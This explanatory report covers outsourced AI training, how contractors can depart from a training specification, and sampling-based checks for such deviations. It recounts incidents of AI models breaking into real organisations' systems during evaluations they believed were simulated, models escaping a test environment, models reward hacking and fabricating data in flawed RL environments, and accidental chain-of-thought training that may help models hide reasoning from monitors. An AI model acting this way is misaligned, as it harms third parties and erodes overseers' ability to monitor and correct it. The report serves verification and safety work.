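# Outsourced AI training: how contractors can depart from a specified training schedule, and how to check

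## What outsourced training is and what a specification fixes

In outsourced training, one organisation (the client) pays another (the provider) to train a machine-learning model. The client usually starts from an existing model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *OVIG*. Training a large model from scratch is often impractical for organisations in fields such as healthcare or finance, so they train an open model further on their own data, and even that requires expensive processors and people who know how to run them.

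The client sets out the starting model, the data, the order of events, the settings, the code and, for some kinds of training, the tasks and the scoring in a training specification. The provider does the training and hands over a finished model. That model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which don't show how they were produced. The client usually can't repeat the training and compare the results either. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that a client that outsources typically lacks the resources to repeat the computation.

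A deviation is any difference between the run the client specified and the run that took place, whether it comes from a mistake, cost-cutting or malice. A deviation is silent when the provider does not mention it and it is not apparent from the delivered results. The verifier is whoever checks for deviations, either the client or a third party.

### Steps, batches and schedules

Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step, the provider's program takes a batch of examples, has the model predict the answers, and measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, which describes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The program adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and the learning rate scales the adjustment. *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' training service for developers, has separate commands for computing gradients from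 the client's data and for updating the model with them. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and each update depends less on which examples are in its batch.

AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business for customers who adapt its Nova models, includes a sample recipe with 100 steps of 32 examples each, a learning rate of 0.00001, a 15-step warm-up and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every 10 steps. A recipe can also fix the data mix, which is the share of training examples that comes from each source. In the sample for the older Nova text models, half the mix is the client's own data and the rest comes from Amazon's categories, such as chat, code and translation. "Responsible AI" makes up 1% of Amazon's half, or 0.5% of the whole mix. The recipe includes general data because a model trained only on a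 narrow task can lose abilities it had before, which the guide calls "catastrophic forgetting".

Two runs can use the same data mix but follow different training schedules. The schedule is the part of the specification that sets what happens at each point in training. Amazon's own models went through four stages: training at a constant learning rate, training as that rate was ramped down, training on longer texts, and finally instruction-following and safety training. The order of examples within a stage is usually random, but a client can specify that order too. In the *VeriML* (2019) protocol, the client sends the provider a seed, a number that determines the program's "random" choices, so the same seed always puts the same examples into the same batches.

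In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts in an environment, a task setting such as a simulated customer database, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program uses this score, called the reward, to adjust the model's weights. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for a commercial service, lists graders that compare strings, run a Python script or use another model to assign a score. The training examples are the model's own attempts, so nobody can list them in advance. The specification therefore defines the environment and the grader instead of a dataset. If the grader is itself a model, the client must also specify its version, instructions and sampling settings.

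### What the client controls and sees

A client that rents machines keeps the most control. *VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) describes an arrangement in which the provider supplies servers, network, operating systems and storage, while the client sets the model's structure and training settings. If the client also runs its own code on these machines, it can read its own logs and copy its own checkpoints. The code is then the specification, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. However, the client still can't see what happens in the provider's hardware and system software. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) pessimistically assumes an attacker who controls all the host's software and hardware except the inside of the main processor.

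Tinker gives the client a little more control. The client writes the data handling, the environment, the loss function (the formula for the error) and the training loop, and runs them on its own computer. Thinking Machines promises to carry out "the exact computation you specified" on its processors. The client's loop feeds in the batches, so the client decides their order, and it can download the finished weights. The client still has to trust that the processors did exactly what the loop specified.

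A client of a managed fine-tuning service fills in a form. At OpenAI, the client uploads a file of examples and may set the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate, or leave each on "auto". None of these settings controls the order of the examples, so a client who cares about order has to find out how the service orders them. (OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.) AWS offers three platforms for customising Nova, which differ in how much of the infrastructure the client has to handle. On one of them, SageMaker training jobs, AWS manages both the storage for the finished checkpoint and the encryption keys, according to the September 2025 version of its *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*. When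 a recipe mixes in Amazon's proprietary data, the client chooses the data by category and percentage, not by individual example.

A contractor who runs the whole job receives a written specification and returns a model, with any logs and reports the contract requires. The specification matters most in this arrangement because people read it. An engineer who finds a field missing fills it with a sensible guess and may never mention it, while a program would usually reject the recipe.

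Some clients train the model themselves and buy only the data or the RL environments. They control every step, setting and ordering decision, but they do not see how the seller made what they bought. A short inspection covers much less of what matters in an environment than in a dataset, which the client can open and read in part, because an environment is software whose behaviour depends on what the model does inside it. Forms of outsourcing can also be combined. For example, under AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), the client can run the reward functions in its own environment while Amazon's platform trains the model.

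### An example order

Suppose an insurer orders a model for handling claims. The figures are invented, but the structure is ordinary. The order is for 10,000 fine-tuning steps of 256 examples each, 2.56 million examples in all:

- 80% domain data, here insurance claims (2,048,000 examples)
- 15% general data (384,000)
- 5% safety examples, which teach the model what to refuse and how (128,000)

The first 8,000 steps use only domain data. The last 2,000 mix general and safety data 3:1, with 192 general and 64 safety examples in each batch. The insurer wants the safety training to come last so that the 8,000 steps of training on claims don't weaken its effect.

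If a provider instead shuffles all 2.56 million examples together and trains on each one once, a count at the end still gives 80%, 15% and 5%, as the client ordered. But a typical batch now holds about 205 domain, 38 general and 13 safety examples from the first step to the last, and there is no final safety phase. The provider has used the specified mix without following the schedule. It would take experiments to find out how much this changes the resulting model's behaviour.

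### What can change, and why

In this example, the insurer also asks for a lower learning rate from step 8,001 and a short RL phase after step 10,000. The RL phase extends the example to environments and rewards: the model processes claims in a simulated claims system, and a grader scores each decision. Deviations from the specification can then be grouped by what they change.

| What changes | Instance in the insurer's order | What still matches |
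|---|---|---|
| Data | The provider loads only 12,800 of the safety examples and repeats each ten times | Shares, order, number of steps |
| Order | The provider shuffles everything together | Every example, exact mix |
| Settings | The learning rate stays level after step 8,000 | All data and their order |
| Environment | The simulated claims system applies last year's policy rules | Number of attempts, grader |
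| Reward | The grader checks the payment but not the written explanation that the client wanted scored | Environment and tasks |
| Starting model | The run begins from an earlier release of the same open model | The whole procedure from step 1 on |

An environment that should be isolated from outside systems may also turn out to be connected to them, as happened at the contractor Irregular.

A provider may depart from the schedule because of error, misunderstanding, cost-cutting or sabotage. If a run crashes and the provider restarts it from the wrong checkpoint, the model sees some batches twice and others never. Dong and colleagues list software bugs and network failures as reasons why a provider may return a wrong model. An engineer may also misunderstand the specification, reading "80/15/5" as the instruction and the two phases as a description of how the client stores its files. To save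 money, a provider might stop at step 9,000, which cuts the computing by a tenth and the safety examples by half, from 128,000 to 64,000. Su and colleagues test several subtler ways to save, including dropping part of each batch and calculating at lower numerical precision. A saboteur might slip 500 altered claims into the domain data to teach the model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) lists backdoors, planted misinformation and plain under-training among a client's concerns.

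You cannot tell from the change what caused it. The shuffled run could result from a default setting nobody switched off, the misreading, a wish to run one simple data pipeline instead of two, or an intention to weaken the safety phase, and the weights could be the same in all four cases. The cause still matters for checking, because a provider who made a mistake will probably hand over records that show it, while a saboteur has a strong reason to hand over false ones.

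### Ambiguity, chance and rounding

Some disputes about deviations arise because the specification is incomplete or ambiguous. If the insurer had written only "80% domain, 15% general, 5% safety", the shuffled run would have complied. Percentages can also be unclear, because they can refer to examples or to tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). If safety examples average 200 tokens and all others 1,000, then 5% of the examples is about 1% of the text. The comment in AWS's sample recipe, "Percent of overall mix", could mean either. A client who leaves the learning rate on "auto" has delegated the choice and has no specified value to hold the provider to.

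The insurer's last phase is also slightly ambiguous. "One quarter safety" might mean exactly 64 safety examples in every batch, or a random draw that averages 64. Under the random draw, batches would commonly contain about 57 to 71 safety examples, and a verifier who expected exactly 64 would raise hundreds of false alarms.

Su and colleagues describe a scheme in which the client's specification leaves the contractor few choices. The client publishes the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the number of steps and the list of weights that may change. The client also publishes the training rule, which covers the optimiser (the exact update formula), loss function, batch size, stopping rule and preprocessing. The specification also includes the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision, which are needed to repeat the run.

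Even a specification this complete does not determine the weights exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that two runs with the same data order and seed can end in different weights if they use different types of graphics processor. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) includes a term for this irreducible noise in its definition of an honest run.

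Su and colleagues define the acceptable runs as all those that follow the specification on supported hardware, and a deviation as any run outside that set. This definition seems right. Under it, rounding differences between two permitted processors are not a deviation, but switching to lower precision is one if the client fixed the precision, even though the errors in the resulting weights may look just as small.

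### How many items to inspect

A verifier can rarely look at everything, so it helps to know what a random sample can find. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items is altered. One random pick misses the altered items with probability 1 − *f*. If the picks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of drawing at least one altered item is therefore

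1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the provider quietly swapped the insurer's 128,000 safety examples for general ones, *f* is 5%, and a random sample of 59 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one of the swapped examples. The required sample size does not depend on the size of the run, so 59 would also be enough for a billion examples. For the same chance at *f* = 1%, the verifier needs 299. For the 500 sabotaged claims, about 0.02% of the total, it needs about 15,300, and a sample of 1,000 would have only about an 18% chance of including one.

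Rearranging the formula shows that reaching a chosen confidence level *p* takes at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *f*) checks. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues use this expression, minus one, to set how often their system should check a training step. If 1% of the insurer's 10,000 steps were corrupt, 99.9% confidence would take 688 checks, or about 7% of the run.

Sampling fails when alterations are rare. If a single step in 10,000 is corrupt, checking 100 different steps finds it 1% of the time, and 95% confidence requires checking 9,500. (The formula allows the same item to be drawn twice. Sampling without repeats gives slightly better odds, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole.) *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* says that a check using much less compute than the training itself will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so its methods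 are meant to detect changes to a substantial fraction of the data. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues instead limit how far any one step can move the weights, which raises *f* by forcing an attacker to corrupt many steps.

An inspector may also draw an altered item without noticing it. If the inspector recognises an altered item with probability *r*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *rf*)^*n*. An inspector who recognises one in five altered examples needs to check 299 examples, compared with 59 for an inspector who recognises them all.

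In the shuffled run, *r* depends entirely on what the verifier inspects. Checking individual examples reveals nothing, however many are checked, because every example is genuine. But almost any batch from the first 8,000 steps reveals the departure if the verifier also has its step number, because about 51 of its 256 examples should not be there. This assumes the batch list describes the run that took place, so some verifiers also use replay, recomputing selected steps to see whether the claimed batches lead to the claimed weights.

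## Cases in which a contractor's environment differed from its specification

There is no publicly known case of a provider silently altering the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The nearest well-documented case involved testing. In 2026, four AI developers learned that Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests unreleased models for dangerous hacking skills, had run their models on machines that could reach the internet, although those machines should have had no outside connection.

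Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest early account of such a case. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told its model, Claude, in every prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and neither company knew. In a few runs, Claude reached the systems of real organisations, treated them as part of the exercise and broke into them.

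### How the open connection came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

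In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which raised the total to seven runs. The July review had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that it had asked to investigate. So at least one of Irregular's tests had an open internet connection in January, six months before either company noticed.

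Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, this time including its RL environments. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about break-ins, but it doesn't show how many environments had smaller mismatches between their description and their settings.

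The other three developers heard about their cases from Irregular, according to OpenAI (2026), StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* (for Meta) and Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

| Developer | When the runs took place | How the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
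| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own reviews in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not disclosed | From Irregular, date not disclosed | First week of August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Google's model entered the systems of three companies, but Google confirmed the intrusions only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google considered disclosure unnecessary because the intrusions had done no harm. In early August, Irregular had declined to tell a reporter whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had already told Google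 about the intrusions by then.

### One cause or several

All four developers describe an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also report that the fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real one. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment. Meta has disclosed the least, saying only that its case happened in "a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", as quoted in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

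Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, attributes all the public disclosures to "the same underlying issue", which it traces to a single test scenario. The company's engineers had picked a fictional company name and checked it, but missed a little-known real domain. Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, with parameters that differ from one experiment to the next. It adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A contractor that runs some tests with a connection and some without has to set the connection correctly each time, in a hurry, so it is easy to see how a mistake could happen.

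The claim of a single scenario is harder to accept, because it conflicts with Anthropic's account. Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each happened in a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the clash of names, so a badly chosen name can't explain the other two. The open network connection could explain all three, so the "one underlying issue" may well be the connection rather than the scenario.

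In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists sharply criticized Irregular's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also counted three explanations for the clash of names: an oversight by staff, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. Irregular proposed rechecking names continuously, which would directly address only the last of these. Woodward said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post gave no total number of incidents, no dates, and no criteria by which anyone else could judge the fixes.

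Not all of the criticism holds up. Woodward thought the "same underlying issue" contradicted Irregular's later remark that internet access was related to many incidents at multiple organisations, but that remark may refer to incidents that did not involve Irregular, of which there were several that summer. The Record also reports that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but the current version of the post does say so. The complaint about the missing total looks stronger now than it did in August, because Irregular wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", yet Google's confirmation came five weeks later.

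The kind of deviation is also unclear. Anthropic calls it a "misunderstanding" in one passage and a "misconfiguration" in another. A misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had different ideas of what they had agreed, and Irregular may have built exactly what it thought the client wanted. If it was a misconfiguration, they agreed on the setup but somebody set the machines up wrongly. Irregular's plan to document each test's setup with its clients "to prevent future misunderstandings" suggests a misunderstanding. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave an explanation closer to a misconfiguration. He said that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

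A written order would probably settle the matter, but neither company has published one. The public knows only what the developers told their models in prompts. A prompt is a poor substitute for a specification because it is written for the model, not for the engineer who configures the network.

### Which checks would have exposed it

Anthropic names several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The companies could have validated every path to the internet before the tests began, monitored the logs in real time, and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Some of these measures take much more work than others.

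Break-ins occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A reader picking transcripts at random would have needed about 55,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one of Anthropic's six runs. But the open connection was presumably present throughout every run on an affected machine, whether or not the model used it, so one attempt to reach an outside address from inside the machine would have revealed it in seconds. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called such checks "basic control measures".

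A connection test is valid only for the configuration it was run on. If the contractor changes parameters between experiments, as Irregular does, someone has to repeat the test after each change.

Live monitoring can catch later changes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that July, in an evaluation where it had deliberately switched on internet access. The environment therefore matched its specification, but some models used the connection for things AISI had not sanctioned. OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the 19 events, reports that the evaluation began on 25 July. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Three days is slow for a live monitor, but much shorter than six months. AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

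Irregular argues that hacking tests are unusually hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, and existing tools flag most of them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed, telling The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Separating permitted attacks from forbidden ones is difficult, but that problem mostly disappears in a test that should have no internet access. In such a test, any traffic to an outside address other than the connection to the model breaks the rule, whatever its purpose.

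Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor had no independent information about the network, so the false description misled it. A verifier who reads a contractor's logs could make the same mistake, and would do better to start from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account of the environment, such as a record of network traffic.

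### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) a month after the first disclosure. In it, the company conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them only with new rules for the organisations that run them.

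Under these rules, tests have no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before each one. The evaluator also has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without a connection. The evaluator then confirms that the exercise is solvable, because a model with no legitimate way to finish is more likely to try an illegitimate one. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

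Anthropic also now recommends that prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

Anthropic also paused RL training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It built a live monitor for these environments like the one for its evaluations, modified so that training would not teach the model to evade it. By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them manually, and others until a newer version of the monitor was ready.

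In April, Anthropic had already frozen all changes to these environments for about a month, partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could collect without doing the work, and it reinstated them only after repairs. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. These figures come from a developer's own training, and Anthropic does not break them down by who built the environments, so they can't be used as an error rate for contractors.

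Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's report.

### What carries over to training environments

A hacking test is built much like an RL environment, so someone can leave a connection open in either, and the same check from inside the machine would find it. The Irregular case also shows that experienced clients with large security teams can be wrong for months about what a contractor is running, which could happen with training runs as well as evaluations.

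The way these faults were discovered does not carry over nearly as well. They became known because models harmed outsiders. The break-ins at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic's own incidents left traces that a search for public addresses and intrusions could find. If the insurer's simulated claims system applied last year's policy rules, the model would learn the wrong rules without breaking into an outside company or leaving a suspicious address in the transcripts, so a search like Anthropic's would miss every one of those runs.

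For the same reason, a client can't infer from this case how common such differences are. Four developers reported trouble, but all with the same contractor. METR (2026), which also tests models for developers, found no evidence in an initial scan that any agent had hacked third parties during its evaluations. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Anthropic incidents. Its November report on Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation of those incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So far, public evidence of what went wrong comes almost entirely from the companies involved.

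A faulty training environment can also do damage that a faulty evaluation cannot, because training changes the model's weights. Anthropic found a small example in its own RL runs. Some tasks on simulated websites had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes made up data or took other improper steps, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. About 0.025% of the RL training episodes of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, showed this kind of behaviour.

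A link between faulty training environments and the break-ins is plausible but unproven. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may make its models too ready to conclude that they are in one. But it found no definite root cause, and the behaviour became less common over Mythos 5's training, when one would expect it to become more common if the environments were steadily teaching it.

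## Cases in which developers' own training runs broke their rules

One of the faults behind Anthropic's April freeze broke the company's own rule that the reward in RL must not depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the training and kept the logs, so it could see everything that a provider's client usually can't, but the fault still affected the training of several models in a row. OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own runs, and Hugging Face had to restart a run after a trillion tokens because of a small bug.

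### Why the reward should ignore the reasoning

Models in RL sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. A model asked to write a program might write one that just returns the answers the tests expect. The program passes, but the model's reasoning may describe the trick. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), describes an experiment in which GPT-4o looked for reward hacking in coding tasks during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

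This works only while training doesn't reward the model for leaving bad behaviour out of its reasoning. Suppose the insurer's model writes "the grader checks only the payment, so I can skip the explanation", and the grader reads this and lowers the score. Training then makes both the skipped explanation and the sentence disclosing it less likely. The model can regain the reward by writing the explanation, or by skipping it without mentioning this in its reasoning. If it learns to do the latter, the bad behaviour continues and the reasoning no longer gives the monitor evidence of it. The rule therefore lets monitors read the reasoning but keeps it away from whatever computes the reward.

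Developers need code to apply this rule, because an RL episode usually ends up as one record containing the reasoning, the actions and the final answer. A program has to remove the reasoning before it passes the rest to the grader. If that step is missing, nothing crashes, and the grader scores the longer text as usual.

### What Anthropic disclosed

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, collects the company's disclosures. The earliest concerns Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was visible to the oversight that shaped its training. Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities, since Anthropic apparently hadn't decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning. If so, Opus 4 is a doubtful example of a deviation, because there was no firm rule to break.

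On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (the document describing the model's tests and risks) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). It then broke this practice twice while training the next Opus model, Opus 4.6. The first error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error and reported it in the Opus 4.6 system card.

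The other error was far larger, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that the error had affected about 8% of the RL episodes of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as well as the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Two later models had the same problem, according to readers' comments under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* that cite Anthropic's figures.

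| Model | Share of RL episodes in which the reward code could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, small error | Under 0.01% |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, large error | About 8%, according to Redwood |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 |

In the same model, Anthropic found an error that affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes but missed another that was at least 800 times as common.

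The large error was confined to three areas of Mythos Preview's training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Before training, Anthropic checked environments for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. During training, monitors read the episodes, and in a test they reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. But as Anthropic describes them, these checks cover the task and the model's actions, so even a careful reading of every episode may not reveal which parts of it the reward code also received.

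### Two inexpensive checks

Redwood argues that somebody could have found the large error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of the episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode, and a sample of 36 has a 95% chance.

Redwood Research adds the condition that the inspector must know the reasoning shouldn't be there. Even an inspector who recognised the fault only one time in five would have had about an 80% chance of catching it in 100 examples, but one who didn't know the rule could have read all 100 without noticing anything wrong.

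The small error affected only 0.01% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including a faulty one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. Redwood accepts that auditing would have had trouble finding this error, and suggests directing some of the effort at the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end. If, hypothetically, all the faulty episodes fell within the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and 100 samples from that stretch would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

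Purely random sampling is a little inefficient even for the large error, because the fault was in the code of particular environments. Checking one episode from each environment would probably have revealed it, however many episodes the run contained.

Redwood also describes a test that a program can run at scale:

1. Take a recorded episode and have the reward code score it.
2. Replace the reasoning with different text, and leave the task, the actions and the final answer as they were.
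3. Score the altered episode and compare.

If the environment follows the rule, the score can't depend on the replacement. If the grader is a model, it may give the same episode a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the tester has to score each version several times and look for a difference larger than this variation.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader may receive the reasoning but respond only to objectionable content. Swapping one harmless text for another would then not change the grade. Replacement text that openly admits to cheating should work better. Reading the grader's input avoids this problem because it shows directly whether the reasoning is included.

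Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such environments before training would have taken "a couple person-weeks" to build. It speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all kept the reasoning out. One commenter on the post was harsher, calling this a solved problem in software development, where developers run automated tests before every serious release, and such tests could have enforced the rule.

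These estimates benefit from hindsight. Redwood knew which rule Anthropic had broken, while an auditor working beforehand has to think of every rule that might be broken. Redwood also notes that there may be no representative sample of episodes before the first full run. But Anthropic had stated this rule publicly and had already caught itself breaking it once, in training Opus 4.6. Checking for the same fault elsewhere was then an obvious step, and it might have prevented the fault in Mythos Preview.

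### How much the exposure changed the models

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason without writing the steps down and to keep a secret while it works. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without being detected. In episodes with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error might have contributed to this rise, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models can't isolate its effect.

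Opus 4.8 allows a slightly better comparison because its exposure was much lower than Opus 4.7's. A reader citing its system card reported that the reduction had no significant effect on the SHADE-Arena results or on tests of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. The reader also noted that Opus 4.8 has less control over what it writes in its reasoning than other recent Anthropic models, which might be a benefit of the lower exposure. Both observations are weak evidence about the effects of exposure because two successive models differ in many other ways.

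Another reader doubted that the error could have mattered, because the affected tasks have results that a program can check, and such a program would not use the reasoning even if it received it. Someone replied that a grader model may well have instructions to penalise bad intentions, and that even one judging only the task would tend to mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account at least partly supports the reply. In some cases, the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is and so might react to such a plan.

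Redwood writes that, for now, the main consequence of these incidents is somewhat less reason to trust the written reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous anyway. It acknowledges that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely much on reading the reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority, and it does not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. One author guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. He suspects the main cause is ordinary training on the models' answers, because the models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply and a habit learned in one carries over to the other.

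Even without the error, earlier models would have influenced the run, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Redwood's complaint is about the developers' process. Developers deliberately keep many things out of training, including the tests they later use to judge whether a model is safe. If a model has trained on something close to such a test, a good result on that test is weak evidence of safety. A company that can't be sure it kept one of these things out of training has less reason to be sure about the others. Redwood adds that training tends to hide such faults, because the model keeps learning to score well and nothing looks broken.

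### A similar error at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on seemingly having kept the reasoning out of its rewards. But OpenAI built a program to detect graders that can see the reasoning, and when it ran the program over its past training runs, it found such graders in the training of several models. One was GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that these graders did little harm.

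OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a general score for how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning, and that score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. It reran the training for a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

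Redwood Research's reviewer found this mostly convincing and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The training could still have had an effect too narrow for the measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a hidden aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the aim while the general score barely moved. The reviewer considers something like this unlikely and tentatively puts the probability at 3%.

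Small percentages can also be misleading in runs this large. OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, that 1% would cover up to 1.5 billion tokens of training.

According to the review, a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on what it left out will find its case very reasonable, but one who assumes that the company selects its evidence will find it "absolutely not convincing". A client reading a provider's report on its own mistake must also decide how far to trust the provider, usually with less information than Redwood had, since OpenAI answered Redwood's questions and revised the post in response.

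### The SmolLM3 restart

SmolLM3 is a small open language model with 3 billion weights, trained on 11 trillion tokens according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). The team had trained on a trillion tokens when it had to start over because of what Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) calls a "subtle tensor parallelism bug".

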